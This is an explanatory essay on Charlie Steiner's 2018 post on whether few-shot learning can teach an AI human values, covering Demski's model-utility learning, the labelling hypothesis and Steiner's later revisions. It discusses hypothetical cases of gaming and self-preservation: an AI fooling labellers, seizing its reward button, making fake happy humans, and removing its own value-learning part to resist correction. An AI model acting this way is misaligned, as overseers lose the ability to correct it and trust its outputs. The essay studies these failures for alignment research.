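# Charlie Steiner's "Can few-shot learning teach AI right from wrong?"

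## The proposal Steiner was answering: teaching an AI by example

Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, published "Can few-shot learning teach AI right from wrong?" on the forum LessWrong on 20 July 2018. In it, he asks whether an AI with a good model of the world could learn what humans value from a few labelled examples. He answers that it could not, because many different concepts fit the same examples and the AI cannot tell which one the humans meant.

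Steiner's question is about value learning, which means having an AI infer what humans value from data instead of writing those values down by hand. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) compared it to recognising cats in a video. Nobody knows how to write a rule that identifies cats, but engineers can train a system to recognise them, and a similar approach might work for good outcomes. Soares argued that even an intelligent machine would need value learning, because it could understand exactly what its operators meant and still pursue something else. People similarly know that natural selection made sex pleasant for the sake of reproduction, yet they use contraceptives.

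Training a system to spot cats is an example of supervised learning. Engineers supply inputs with the right answers, such as photographs labelled "cat" or "no cat", and adjust the system until its outputs match the labels. In unsupervised learning, the system takes in raw data without labels, such as hours of video, and picks up regularities as it gets better at predicting that data. People have to produce the labels, while raw data is easy to get, so designers would like the system to learn mostly from raw data.

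Vanschoren (2018), in *Meta-Learning*, described few-shot learning as training an accurate model on only a few examples, given earlier experience with very similar tasks for which plenty of data exist. In a typical exercise, the system has already seen many pictures of some classes of object and must then learn to recognize N new classes from K examples of each. In Prototypical Networks, one method in Vanschoren's survey, a few examples can be enough because nearly all the learning happens in the earlier tasks. Those tasks train a network to represent pictures as points in a space, so that pictures of one class land close together. Given five pictures of an unfamiliar animal, the system only has to average their positions. It then assigns a later picture to whichever class has the nearest average.

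This appealed to people thinking about values. An earlier forum post, *Communicating concepts in value learning*, described the hope that a value learner could grasp a concept from a few examples if it had unlabelled data to fill in the gaps. The examples would serve as an extensional definition, one that shows instances of a concept instead of stating a rule. In logic, an extensional definition lists every member of the class. Nobody can list every good state of the world, so the learner has to infer the rest from a small sample.

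### How many concepts fit the same examples

In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed that engineers train simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic motive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that such an AI might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard answered that no superintelligence would make so crude a mistake, though Soares notes that he later acknowledged the flaw. Yudkowsky replied to Hibbard's answer in his essay *Magical Categories*, which centres on a counting argument.

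A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, each on or off, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, a number with 19,729 digits. A concept here is any way of sorting those images into positive and negative, so there are 2^(2^65,536) concepts.

The same arithmetic is easier to check on an image of two pixels by two. There are 16 such images and 2^16, or 65,536, concepts, each a different way to sort the images into positive and negative. If ten of the images are labelled, 64 concepts still agree with every label. For each of the six unlabelled images, 32 of those concepts make it positive and 32 make it negative. Each further label halves the number of remaining concepts, but they stay evenly split on every unlabelled image. Getting down to a single concept at Yudkowsky's size would require labelling all 2^65,536 images.

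A learner gets past this through its inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer one generalization over others that fit the data equally well. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove the count in general form and give a small example. An unknown function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns numbers in the same range. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Most people would guess that it returns 0 for 0, assuming that the function returns whatever it receives. But the rule x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), taking the remainder after division by 19, also matches all three observations, and it returns 9 for 0. About 288 quintillion functions fit the data, and they divide equally among the nineteen possible answers for 0.

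A few-shot learner acquires its bias from earlier tasks, but it still needs some preference at the start. Ebtekar and colleagues show that learning how to learn is itself a learning problem, so the same counting argument applies, and the tasks already seen place no logical constraint on the next one.

Learning still works in practice. The count treats every sorting as equally likely, but in the real world some are more likely than others. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, found that real datasets compress far better than random ones, and that neural networks are also biased towards simple patterns. The language model GPT-3 gave higher probability to sequences that a short formula could generate, and so did language models with random, untrained weights. Networks designed for images even did well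 on tables of airline delays. So a learner can succeed on many problems when its biases match how the data was produced.

This is only partly reassuring for value learning. A bias toward simplicity helps if the concept the humans mean to convey is the simplest one that fits the examples, and Yudkowsky doubts this for a concept like "smile". Suppose the training set has three smiles as positive examples, and frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative ones. Later the AI encounters a molecular smiley face. Two classifications can both fit every training label, even though one includes the molecular face and the other excludes it. The AI will adopt one based on how it generalizes, and that may not be the one the people wanted. A person who rejects the molecular face at a glance is drawing on many values that were not needed to classify the three smiles.

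Testing the system on new examples does not necessarily expose the problem. Yudkowsky retells a story, which may or may not be true, about an army project to detect camouflaged tanks. The researchers trained a network on 100 photographs, and it then classified another 100 perfectly. In the army's own trials, it did no better than chance. In both sets, the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days. The network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones, and the second set could not reveal this.

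A commenter under *Communicating concepts in value learning* extended the worry by imagining an AI with superhuman engineering skill that is shown millions of good burritos and millions of bad ones, then asked for something like the good ones. A burrito with a self-replicating nanobot inside resembles the good burritos in every respect the examples cover, because none of the examples contains a nanobot. The reply was that an AI that had only seen scans of burritos might miss the danger, but one that had also observed people eating them, and what happened next, would deserve more trust. On this view, the AI should learn about the world before it learns about burritos.

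### Three ways to teach bridge-building

That idea is central to *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), the post by alignment researcher Abram Demski that Steiner was responding to. Demski later included it in a collection, *Alternate Alignment Ideas* (2019), under the description "brainstorming". The post's running example is a system that learns to build bridges from examples.

The simplest design trains a large neural network to distinguish recordings of successful bridge-building from recordings of anything else, then uses the network's output to guide the system's actions. Because the network classifies raw observations, anything that produces the right observations counts as success, including a video of bridge-building played in front of the system's own camera. Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an explanatory article on this difficulty, gives a simpler example in which a person presses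 a reward button on seeing an apricot on a plate. The system gets the reward if it provides a real apricot, but also if it provides a convincing fake or seizes the button. The designers care about something in the world, but they have trained the system on signals that normally accompany it.

The designers can add the video trick to the training set as a negative example. Demski objects that they would need to think of every such trick in advance, and that the classifier stays fixed while the rest of the system keeps learning.

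Model-utility learning puts a model of the world between the camera and the classifier. Steiner (2019), in *How to get value learning and reference wrong*, credits the name to Demski. The AI first builds the model from unlabelled observations, aiming only to predict well. Separately, it learns a classifier that takes states of the model as input. When the AI is shown examples of bridge-building, it works out what physically happened in each, then finds a test on physical situations that agrees with the labels. To judge a plan, it predicts the resulting situation and applies the test to it.

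This seems to deal with the video, since a good model would represent a screen in front of a camera as a screen, not a bridge. Demski thinks one might reasonably expect the AI to reject even tricks that nobody had foreseen, and for the right reason. A commenter doubted this because a camera receiving certain images is also a physical event, so the classifier could learn to detect that event instead of the bridge, and the AI would fool itself again. The doubt is fair, but negative examples help somewhat here, because a case with a screen and no bridge, labelled negative, separates the two hypotheses.

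The design is also meant to keep working when the AI's model of the world changes. Soares describes how such a change could cause a failure in a system that programmers train to make diamond. They label outcomes by counting carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and they write a tool that finds the atoms in the system's model. Then the system adopts a better model of physics, whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool no longer finds any atoms, so the system becomes indifferent between nearly all outcomes. Under model-utility learning, the AI keeps the original examples and relearns the classifier from them whenever its model changes. Soares had sketched a similar repair and thought it would take new ideas to make it work.

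### What no negative example can rule out

Demski's objection to model-utility learning starts from the fact that somebody has to label the examples. A world model good enough to include bridges will also include the people doing the labelling. The intended concept therefore has a rival, the labelling hypothesis, on which "building a bridge" means whatever humans labelled as building a bridge. Demski defines this hypothesis narrowly, so that it covers only physical situations that were recorded as training examples for this system and that humans labelled as building a bridge. "Whatever humans would label" is a different and broader hypothesis.

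The labelling hypothesis always fits the training data at least as well as the concept the humans meant. If the labellers make no mistakes, both hypotheses match every label. But if a labeller mistakenly marks a half-collapsed bridge as a success, only the labelling hypothesis matches that label, since a human did label the bridge a success. Each such mistake makes the labelling hypothesis more accurate than the intended concept on the training data.

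Negative examples cannot refute the labelling hypothesis. To refute it, the designers would need a negative example that humans had labelled as bridge-building. But an example only counts as negative if the designers label it negative, and the labelling hypothesis predicts that label too.

The commenter who had raised the point about camera images also asked whether this was just overfitting. For example, an AI that learns the piano in a green room might conclude that playing the piano means playing it in a green room. The designers can fix that mistake by adding a recording from a blue room, but adding recordings can't fix the original problem, because humans label every one of them.

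The objection shows that the data cannot guarantee an AI will learn the concept of bridges, not that it would adopt the labelling hypothesis. With clean labels, the two hypotheses fit the data equally well, so the choice depends on the learner's inductive bias. A learner whose bias favours bridges over labelling sessions would pick bridges. But Demski regards the labelling hypothesis as simple, in which case a general preference for simplicity is not much protection. The problem arises even for a concept as ordinary as a bridge, so it does not depend on the subtlety of human values. *The Pointers Problem*, a later post that took its name from Demski's series, locates the conceptual difficulty in the "pointers" and not in the "values".

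Demski's suggestion, human hypothesis evaluation, keeps the unsupervised model but has people give feedback on the AI's hypotheses as well as on examples. Demski is not sure how this should work. One version asks people to classify made-up cases, including bridges in imaginary worlds where nobody is labelling anything. The intended concept includes such bridges and the narrow labelling hypothesis does not, so people's answers can distinguish the two. But the AI must explain its learned models in terms people understand, which is itself a large unsolved problem. The answers also don't seem to rule out the broader hypothesis, because the people judging an imaginary bridge are real, and "whatever those people would say yes to" fits their answers perfectly.

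The suggestion draws on a lesson from an older problem. An AI that predicts its future reward and acts to maximise it has an incentive to tamper with whatever issues the reward. Designers can keep punishing new forms of tampering as they think of them, without end, or they can have the AI score its plans with its current utility function (the numerical measure of how good an outcome is), so that it gains nothing by changing the scores it will receive later. Demski observes that this change makes a whole series of patches unnecessary, although designers then end up writing new ones for subtler problems.

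One commenter under the post was not ready to give up on model-utility learning. The commenter found it frustrating that one could build an AI with a good model of the world, point at some things in it and ask for more of the same, only for the AI to learn the category of things that cause humans to include them as examples. The AI might then produce sights that would "hack your brain if you were alive to see them". The commenter wondered whether a better understanding of reference, the relation between a word, gesture or example and what it is meant to pick out, would fix this, and whether the design was still close to right. Demski shared the feeling that it should work if one could tell the system what mistake it was making, but replied that such failures seem to require a change in the feedback loop. Demski also suspected that a utility function was the wrong thing to extract from people,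 and that an AI should try to learn what a human would want it to do in a given situation. This would also require the AI to describe its own possible states of mind in terms a person could follow.

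## The July 2018 post and its argument

Steiner's post grew out of Demski's. Steiner accepted that model-utility learning doesn't work, but felt that it should, and suspected that a few confusing details kept it from working. He looked for them by studying a simplified AI that learns human values instead of bridge-building.

### What the toy AI would learn

The AI has the three parts of a model-utility learner, which Steiner listed again in 2019: a world model learned without labels, a classifier trained on labelled examples of good behaviour, and a rule to follow whatever strategies lead to states the classifier rates as strongly good. The classifier rates sequences of states, so it could in principle tell a patient who has recovered from someone who was never ill.

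Steiner thought building these parts would take many breakthroughs, but he assumed for the sake of argument that they all worked. He still predicted that the AI "will immediately, deeply fail", because the classifier would learn something other than what people meant.

His first two reasons come from image recognition. A network trained to recognise dogs may learn the texture of fur or the shape of an eye but not the outline of the whole animal, so its concept lacks features that matter to people. It may also treat the grass behind the dog as important to being a dog. Soares gives an example of how a missing feature could mislead a value learner. Trained on real cases of happy people and pointless suffering, it might learn that human-shaped things that say they are happy are valuable, and start building animatronic ones. The people assembling the examples could easily have left out animatronic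 figures because it seemed too obvious that these don't count.

Research on image networks partly supports Steiner's argument. Geirhos and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe networks that fail to recognise a cow on a beach and may report a herd of grazing sheep on a green hillside with no animals. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), networks trained on backgrounds alone classified about 40–50% of images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Steiner's fur example has less support. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture and colour separately and found that a standard kind of image network depended mostly on local shape. This fits Steiner's example of a dog's eye better than his example of fur. Newer designs and training methods reduced this dependence substantially.

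The background problem also has a partial remedy. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) describes an experiment on a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers retrained only the last layer, which turns the network's features into an answer, using images whose backgrounds no longer matched the objects. The network then relied less on backgrounds and lost almost no accuracy on the original photographs. Evidently, it had already learned enough about the objects but had been giving too much weight to their surroundings.

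This is encouraging for Steiner's design, in which a classifier also works from features the AI has already learned. But the researchers knew that backgrounds were the problem, and nobody has a comparable list of misleading features for human values. The problem also persists in images. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) attributes up to 15% of the best models' errors on man-made objects to misleading associations of this kind. Researchers were still building tests for such associations in 2025. One test, described in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, involves training networks on generated pictures in which 90% of companion dogs stand in snow and 90% of working dogs stand in jungle.

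Steiner expected the AI's unlabelled observations to help with missing and spurious features, but only in the way more data would. He also worried that the AI might describe the world at a different level of abstraction than people do. People have particular ways of grouping atoms into objects and of understanding one another. An AI could use other groupings, and the examples might resemble each other more closely in terms no human had thought of. Suppose the positive examples all show friends eating together. An AI that models the scene as body chemistry might find that some hormone level separates these examples from the negative ones more neatly than friendship does.

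### A rival that fits better

All these difficulties come from concepts that fit the examples about as well as the intended one. Under the labelling hypothesis, a wrong concept may fit the examples *better* than the right one. This is a different problem, although the post does not distinguish the two.

Steiner writes that the true explanation for the training examples is that humans picked them, and that "we are hoping that the AI isn't smart enough" to learn this. He states the labelling hypothesis broadly, as "the sort of thing humans select for the training set". Unlike Demski's narrow version, this covers things that nobody has labelled yet, including things that would fool the labellers. Steiner imagines "marketing examples", designed to be persuasive even if that makes them less good, and a series of flashing lights that would make anyone watching press the button to include it. Both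 count as good under the labelling hypothesis, so an AI that had learned it would have a reason to produce them.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, had already explained why such a hypothesis fits so well. In his example, one person puts objects on a pedestal, and another presses a button on seeing a strawberry there. A chain of causes runs from the strawberry farm to the strawberry, then to the second person's judgement and finally to the button. A concept from late in the chain can reflect everything earlier, but an early one can't reflect later events, so a labelling mistake, like the half-collapsed bridge marked as a success, favours "whatever presses the button" over "strawberry".

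A better inductive bias could solve the first problem, where the competing concepts fit the data almost equally well. It can't permanently solve the second, because the wrong concept's advantage in fit grows as labels accumulate. Steiner made the same point in 2019, writing that even a very good prior (the learner's initial preference among hypotheses) won't help if an undesirable program reliably fits the data better.

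An example with invented numbers, not taken from any of these authors, shows how much this matters. Suppose the intended concept predicts each label with 98% accuracy, because labellers make a mistake 2% of the time, while the labelling hypothesis predicts every label with certainty. We can compare the two by the probability each gave to the observed labels. We can measure the gap in bits, where each bit doubles the odds in favour of the better hypothesis.

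After 20 labels without a mistake, the intended concept assigns the data a probability of 0.98^20, or about 0.67, while its rival assigns it 1. The intended concept is only about 0.6 bits behind, so the learner's prior decides between them. Even if one of the 20 labels had been a mistake, the gap would be about 6 bits, or odds of roughly 73 to 1. A learner whose prior favored the intended concept by a billion to one, or about 30 bits, would still strongly favor it.

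After 1,000 labels with 20 mistakes, the gap is

980 × log₂(1/0.98) + 20 × log₂(1/0.02) ≈ 28.6 + 112.9 ≈ 141 bits.

The odds against the intended concept are now about 4 × 10^42 to 1. The gap grows by about 0.14 bits per label on average, so the billion-to-one preference is cancelled out after roughly 210 labels. More careful labelling slows the growth but doesn't stop it. With one mistake in 1,000 labels, and an intended concept that allows for that lower error rate, the gap is still about 11 bits.

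So learning from only a few examples offers some protection against the labelling hypothesis, if the learner starts with a suitable bias. The calculation also favours the labelling hypothesis by assuming that it predicts every mistake. An AI could predict them all only if its model of the world included the labelling itself, or if it understood the labellers well enough to know when they would make mistakes. The hypothesis would give no advantage to an AI that couldn't predict their mistakes.

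### Does failure follow?

Steiner's prediction of failure doesn't follow from the existence of rival concepts. He calls the intended concept "a very small target to hit", but it is hard to hit only if the learner's inductive bias favors the rivals. Steiner also asserts that the AI's model will contain no exact counterpart of the human concept. That may be true, but he offers no evidence for it, and the model could still contain a close counterpart.

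His claim that a failure would be deep is better supported. Besides sorting the situations it meets into good and bad, the toy AI searches for strategies that its classifier rates as strongly good, and such a search can turn a small error into a large one. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who explains that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, a system that optimizes it will often push the others to extreme values.

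For example, suppose an AI tries to maximise the number of human-shaped objects that appear happy, and its objective ignores their size and whether they matter morally. In nearly all of human experience, such objects have been people roughly two metres tall. But the AI can make far more of them if they are tiny, and the smallest things able to mimic happiness have little moral worth. A classifier could therefore agree with people about almost every situation that has ever occurred and still lead the AI to produce a terrible outcome.

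The word "immediately" is harder to defend, at least for the labelling hypothesis. Yudkowsky points out that an AI might understand only strawberries during development and the labeller's psychology later, so the trouble would start once it passes some high level of intelligence. Steiner himself wrote in 2019 that this problem won't appear until the AI is very smart and operating outside its training conditions. The delay is little comfort, because the problem might not show up in tests on a less capable version.

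The AI might also notice that its examples leave something open, and ask about it. Taylor and colleagues (2016) list this first among eight research topics, calling it "inductive ambiguity identification". Asking the right questions is difficult. Soares imagines a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about elevation, and asks whether brains matter only long after its programmers have lost interest.

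Yudkowsky also notes that a wrong concept can pass when the AI tests its understanding. If the AI makes a plastic strawberry that fools the labeller, the labeller presses the button. The wrong concept also passes if the AI presses the button itself. The AI would do better to describe the possible meanings and ask people which they meant, but they would have to understand the description, a difficulty Demski's proposal also faced.

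### Looking where people point

Steiner argues that the toy AI fails because it can't do reference. Two people without a common language can still communicate by pointing, because each looks for what the other has in mind. The AI, by analogy, looks at the finger instead of what it points to. Since similar failures occur in many other designs, Steiner thinks the cause is a general confusion about reference rather than the details of this design.

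Steiner wanted the AI to reason about human intentions and categories by taking what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance. Taking this stance means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. In the invented example, such an AI would assume the labellers were trying to mark good outcomes and occasionally made mistakes. If it understood them well enough, it could explain all 20 mistakes, as the labelling hypothesis does, and still conclude that the labels were about good outcomes.

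This weakens the argument from better fit. The best explanation of the labels has to include the labellers, but the AI doesn't have to pursue everything in that explanation. The toy AI can't make this distinction, because it pursues whatever its classifier has learned to recognise.

Yudkowsky considers building the distinction in by forbidding the learned concept from depending on the AI's model of the labeller. But the AI might then learn a concept of "strawberry" elaborate enough to contain a hidden account of what fools the labeller. Training would favour that concept because it would predict the labels better than the ordinary one. A limit on the concept's complexity might prevent this, and Yudkowsky thinks the problem is not impossible to solve.

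Steiner adds that before designers turn the AI on, they must understand its reasoning about intentions well enough to connect that reasoning to its motivation. Without this connection, as Soares argued, a machine can know what people intended and have no motivation to act on it. Designers must make the connection in advance because a system with the wrong values may resist getting better ones. Soares gives the example of an AI that highly rates worlds full of fake happy humans. It predicts that further training would lower this rating and lead it to make fewer fake humans. By its current ratings, its best action may be to remove the part of itself that learns values.

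Steiner grants that the toy AI probably wouldn't stay stable while improving itself, accept correction, make sense to humans, or fail safely if people told it the wrong thing. He sets these problems aside to ask how people could tell an AI anything and have it understand what they meant. He planned two further posts on that question but never published them.

Steiner distinguished between kinds of concepts an AI would need to understand. He called diamonds, bridges and age-appropriate films "stuff", and IBM had recently trained a recommendation system to learn guidelines from examples. But people also want an AI to learn about processes. Here he cited cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework in which an AI helps a person while inferring the person's goal from their actions, illustrated with movement around a grid. Love seems to be neither stuff nor a process, and Steiner suspected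 that human flourishing might be the same. An AI might grasp such concepts through language and verbal reasoning, or as variables that help it predict other things. They look harder to teach by example than bridges, because an example of love can only show what people do out of it.

### Philosophy and the comments

Steiner looked through the philosophical literature on reference for a recipe, or at least some useful insights, but was disappointed. Much of it treats reference as something that sentences possess. Some philosophers, he reports, see a serious problem in how a sentence about Vanya Ivanova can refer to the right person when several people have that name. Steiner thought this silly, since no computer can perceive a "reference-essence". He wanted to know what a listener does to interpret a reference. Paul Grice's work on implicature, which concerns how listeners work out what a speaker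 means beyond the literal words, was closer to what he wanted. So was the work of the philosopher Kent Bach, but Steiner didn't think it was precise or functional enough to be useful in AI.

He may have dismissed the Vanya Ivanova problem too quickly. An AI assistant told to write to Vanya Ivanova has to decide which person with that name is meant. A philosopher might say that the answer depends on whom the speaker has met or whom the conversation has already mentioned, and an AI could use those facts.

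The post drew three comments. One reader recommended *On the Origin of Objects*, a 1996 book by the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, but warned that it contained no formal recipe. Steiner replied that he would get it from the library, then added that it was already checked out. According to the tribute *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, Smith asked in the book what has to be true of a system before it can register something as an object in the world.

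The reader listed a few of the book's ideas. All reference is indexical, which means it depends on the position of whoever is referring, as "here" and "you" do. The reader compared this to physical forces such as magnetism. References that seem independent of position develop out of indexical ones, through a process like image stabilization in a camera. Abstractions get their meaning from translation between them and direct, detailed engagement with things. Toribio (1999), in *Extruding Intentionality from the Metaphysical Flux*, a critical review of the book, explains the stabilization as the subject's work of holding on to an object by compensating for changes in the relation between them. Since the subject never fully succeeds, no representation is completely independent of context.

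In *The middle distance*, Keer (2019) retells Smith's easiest example. An ordinary sunflower turns with the sun and stops when the sun goes behind a tree. An imaginary "super-sunflower" keeps turning at about a quarter of a degree per minute, so it faces roughly the right way when the sun comes out again. Smith regards tracking something while out of contact with it as the forerunner of meaning.

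The comparison with Steiner's AI is suggestive because people want the AI to track what is good even when the labels are missing or wrong. But the example doesn't explain how a system comes to track one thing rather than another. A flower that tracked the sun would move exactly like one that tracked the place where light would next appear. Keer also says that the flower is too simple to have real content, and admits to getting lost in the more complicated account that follows. Toribio argues that Smith never explains the division between subject and object without assuming something like it from the start. Smith's book probably wouldn't have given Steiner the recipe he wanted.

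A comment beneath Keer's essay mentions an idea from the philosopher Hilary Putnam that seems closer to what Keer needed. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people knew the difference. An AI might similarly refer to human values without a complete classifier for them, if its designers could make it defer to people in the right way.

The remaining commenter on Steiner's post singled out his remark about hoping that the AI isn't smart enough, calling it a good point and a likely source of "Goodharting" as systems become more capable. The term comes from Goodhart's law, which holds that optimizing a measure tends to break its link with what it was meant to measure. Here the labels are the measure. A weak AI may have few ways to get a positive label besides doing something good, but a more capable one could also work out which flashing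 lights would make a person press the button.

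## How Steiner revised the argument, 2019 to 2022

Steiner abandoned his two planned sequels because he came to think he had misunderstood the problem. He explained why on 26 February 2019 in *How to get value learning and reference wrong*, which quotes from both drafts. The 2018 post had assumed that reference was a separate skill, so that anyone who understood it could add it to a model-utility learner, but he now thought this was false.

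### Reference as a game

The first draft, "Reference as a game", asked whether engineers could train an AI to play a guessing game in which it sees a few objects and has to find the category a human would think obvious. Steiner knew this skipped some hard questions, such as whether people always have one definite concept in mind, but a game has a score, and engineers know how to train an AI to raise it.

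In Steiner's example, some gestures and broken Latin are enough to get an ancient Roman to pick out horses. The word "equus" carries only a dozen or so bits, although a program that recognises horses might be very long. Potassium-40, a radioactive form of potassium, isn't physically complicated, but the Roman would need many lessons about the world before he could recognise it in a wide range of contexts. In effect, his brain has a short code for horses and a long one for potassium-40. Steiner wanted the AI to have short codes for the same concepts that people do.

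This is a proposal about inductive bias, because a learner can treat each extra bit of code as halving a concept's starting odds. If "horse" has a 12-bit code and the labelling hypothesis has a 1,000-bit code, "horse" starts 988 bits ahead. If the labelling hypothesis gains 0.14 bits per label, as in the earlier example, it needs about 7,000 labels to catch up.

The labelling hypothesis does catch up eventually. Steiner saw that an AI that played the game perfectly would still learn "the things the humans would give as examples". The short codes may also help less than the calculation implies. A person can easily grasp the idea of "whatever this foreigner would point at", so an AI with human-like codes might have a short code for the labelling hypothesis too.

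### Treating the examples as moves

Steiner thought a different game might help, and took the idea from inverse reinforcement learning. An ordinary reinforcement learner is given a reward function, which scores what happens, and learns to act to get a high score. An inverse reinforcement learner watches someone else act and infers their reward function. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) identified two flaws in using this method to teach a robot human values. First, a robot that adopted its owner's reward function would want coffee for itself in the morning. Designers can fix this by making the robot aim to maximise the owner's reward instead. Second, the method assumes people act as efficiently as they can, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot how to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps and show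 the robot where the spare coffee is.

Their cooperative version is a game played by a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot starts with a range of possible reward functions and narrows it down by watching the human act. Since the players share a reward, the human has reason to teach and the robot has reason to learn.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. The human makes two items, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. Working alone, a person whose θ is 0.52 would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each is worth only 1. But a robot that expects people to act as if they were alone learns from this only that θ is above one half. If it began by treating all values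 of θ as equally likely, its average estimate is now 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to the person, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. The person does better to make one of each, because the robot then takes θ to be one half and makes 50 of each. The person loses 0.04 at first but gains 3.2 afterwards.

Steiner distinguished an inverse reinforcement learner, which tries to copy whatever generated its data, from a cooperative one, which assumes the data come from an agent who knows the true reward. This is a loose account of the first method, which also infers a reward, but it conveys his point. Under the labelling hypothesis, the AI predicts which examples people will give, whereas in a cooperative game it would try to infer what they mean to convey. If they show it strawberries but never plastic strawberries, it would take that choice as a sign that plastic ones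 don't count, even though a realistic one could fool the people.

Steiner thought he was about to finish the post with a good result, but then he noticed that his argument was circular. In the cooperative game, the designers stipulate that one player is the human. An AI in the real world receives its examples through a chain that includes people, their software and a camera, and it could treat that whole chain as the other player. It would then be back to learning what the chain labels as a strawberry. To prevent this, the designers have to specify that the other player is the humans, and Steiner realised that this specification "is itself a reference".

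The circle shows that the game can't produce reference from nothing, but it leaves open whether designers could start the AI off with a rough indication of who the humans are and let it refine that. Steiner later treated this as an open problem in *Goodhart: Endgame*, where he asks how simple an AI's initial state can be if the AI is still to learn that humans are what it should learn about.

### Why the third draft failed

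If the AI has to pick out humans before it can play, it needs a good model of humans from the start. The third draft, "Passing the buck to human intuition", was about how an AI could model people on their own terms instead of as ideal agents with defects. Steiner says the biggest problem was that this is "really, really hard". He was also still trying to fit everything into the model-utility design, which needs to pass something called "the values" to the planner. His models of people contained associations, rules of thumb and verbal reasoning, none of which was "the values".

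Steiner compared goodness to heaps. Nobody has an exact definition of a heap, and whether people call a pile of sand a heap depends on the context, but nobody minds. People's judgements of what is good also depend on context, yet they tend to assume that goodness has an essence to extract. Even if an AI copied the human picture of the world and found goodness in it, it would still have to make decisions. It could decide as humans do, but people already have complaints about how humans decide. Otherwise it would have to translate goodness into something it could maximise or a procedure it could follow, which was the original problem.

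### Modelling people as people do

Steiner returned to the intentional stance in later posts, and now treated it as the main problem. He described a dilemma for anyone who fits a model of humans to human behaviour. Assuming that people always act optimally implies that those who buy lottery tickets or drive without a seatbelt value these things in themselves, and an AI serving those values would preserve them into the far future. The same assumption implies that people don't care much about the survival of humanity, since they aren't taking the best action to secure it.

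If the designers let the model include laziness, bias and ignorance, it can explain the same behaviour in more ways. A driver who doesn't wear a seatbelt might enjoy being free of it, or might want to live but be careless. A person's actions therefore reveal less about their values as the model allows for more mistakes.

An AI could predict people well without learning their values. For example, it could predict their actions from the positions of their atoms and model them as assigning high utility to whatever they are about to do. Its predictions would be excellent, but it would never count anything they did as a mistake. Steiner had once believed that an AI with the right kind of human model would learn human values automatically if engineers trained it to predict well. He came to suspect that no such model exists, because any model flexible enough to learn human values could also learn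 to predict people without thinking about them as people do. If so, the AI would have to learn from humans how they model people, even where it had a more accurate method.

The AI couldn't apply this way of thinking only to the humans, either. In *The AI is the model*, Steiner supposes that he wants to go to the gym and that the AI's most accurate model of the world is about atoms. He doesn't want any particular arrangement of atoms, so to represent his desire, the AI needs concepts of "go" and "gym" that match his, as well as a concept of him. This is why he calls abstraction "contagious". He compares the result with an animal's *umwelt*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as an animal perceives it. A tick's umwelt consists largely of things to climb on and warm-blooded mammals, which it recognises by smell and temperature.

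This counts against the 2018 design, which separated the planner from the classifier that rated its plans. A utility function that captured everything people care about would have to cover whole histories of the world, and Steiner thinks it would be far too big to build. The planner would instead have to keep querying the AI's human-like model, and if engineers trained the two together, they would come to depend on each other. People also have opinions about how an AI should reason, and these could change the planner. He concluded that designers shouldn't expect to find a separate "human values" object, because the whole AI would be that object. His argument works best against a complete utility function written out in advance. The toy AI of 2018 only needed a classifier that could rate one plan at a time, which a designer might be able to keep separate from the planner.

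The question of which human model to use remained. Steiner (2020), in *Gricean communication and meta-preferences*, approached it through Grice's account of communication, in which people understand each other by modelling each other. Suppose Charlie flashes his headlights to tell another driver to check hers. In the simplest model, he flashes them because he thinks hers need checking. At the second layer, she knows this is why he is flashing. At the third, he knows she will interpret it this way. At the fourth, she knows he is flashing because he expects her to treat it as a sign of what he is thinking. Someone who could reason only at the first layer would treat other people as machines that respond to stimuli. People could add layers forever, but in practice they need only a few.

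Values lead to a similar regress. If values exist only as parts of some model of humans, the AI has to use one of these models, and Steiner's answer to which one is "the one humans think is best". But the AI needs a model of humans to find out what they think is best, and humans may have preferences about that model too. These are meta-preferences, or preferences about one's own preferences, including how one wants to be modelled.

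Steiner considered two ways to stop the regress. The first was to look for a model of humans that would approve of itself when consulted. The second was to use a few layers, as drivers do, and hope that the crudeness of the first layer no longer mattered by the fourth. He was drawn to the second, but saw that the analogy with driving was imperfect. A driver's mind contains all the layers, and each deeper one is a smaller part of the one above it. With values, each new layer is a bigger agent wrapped around the last, so the layers keep growing instead of settling. People are also inconsistent, and they can't form opinions about a complete model of themselves because they can't hold one in their heads.

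### A law about interpretations

In 2021 Steiner published *Reducing Goodhart*, a sequence of five posts that he later rewrote thoroughly. He had meant to write about AI designs that escape Goodhart's law, but became convinced that framing the problem this way was making him talk nonsense. When people apply the law to value learning, they usually assume that humans have true values and that the AI's approximation to them is the measure, so any error in the approximation looks fatal.

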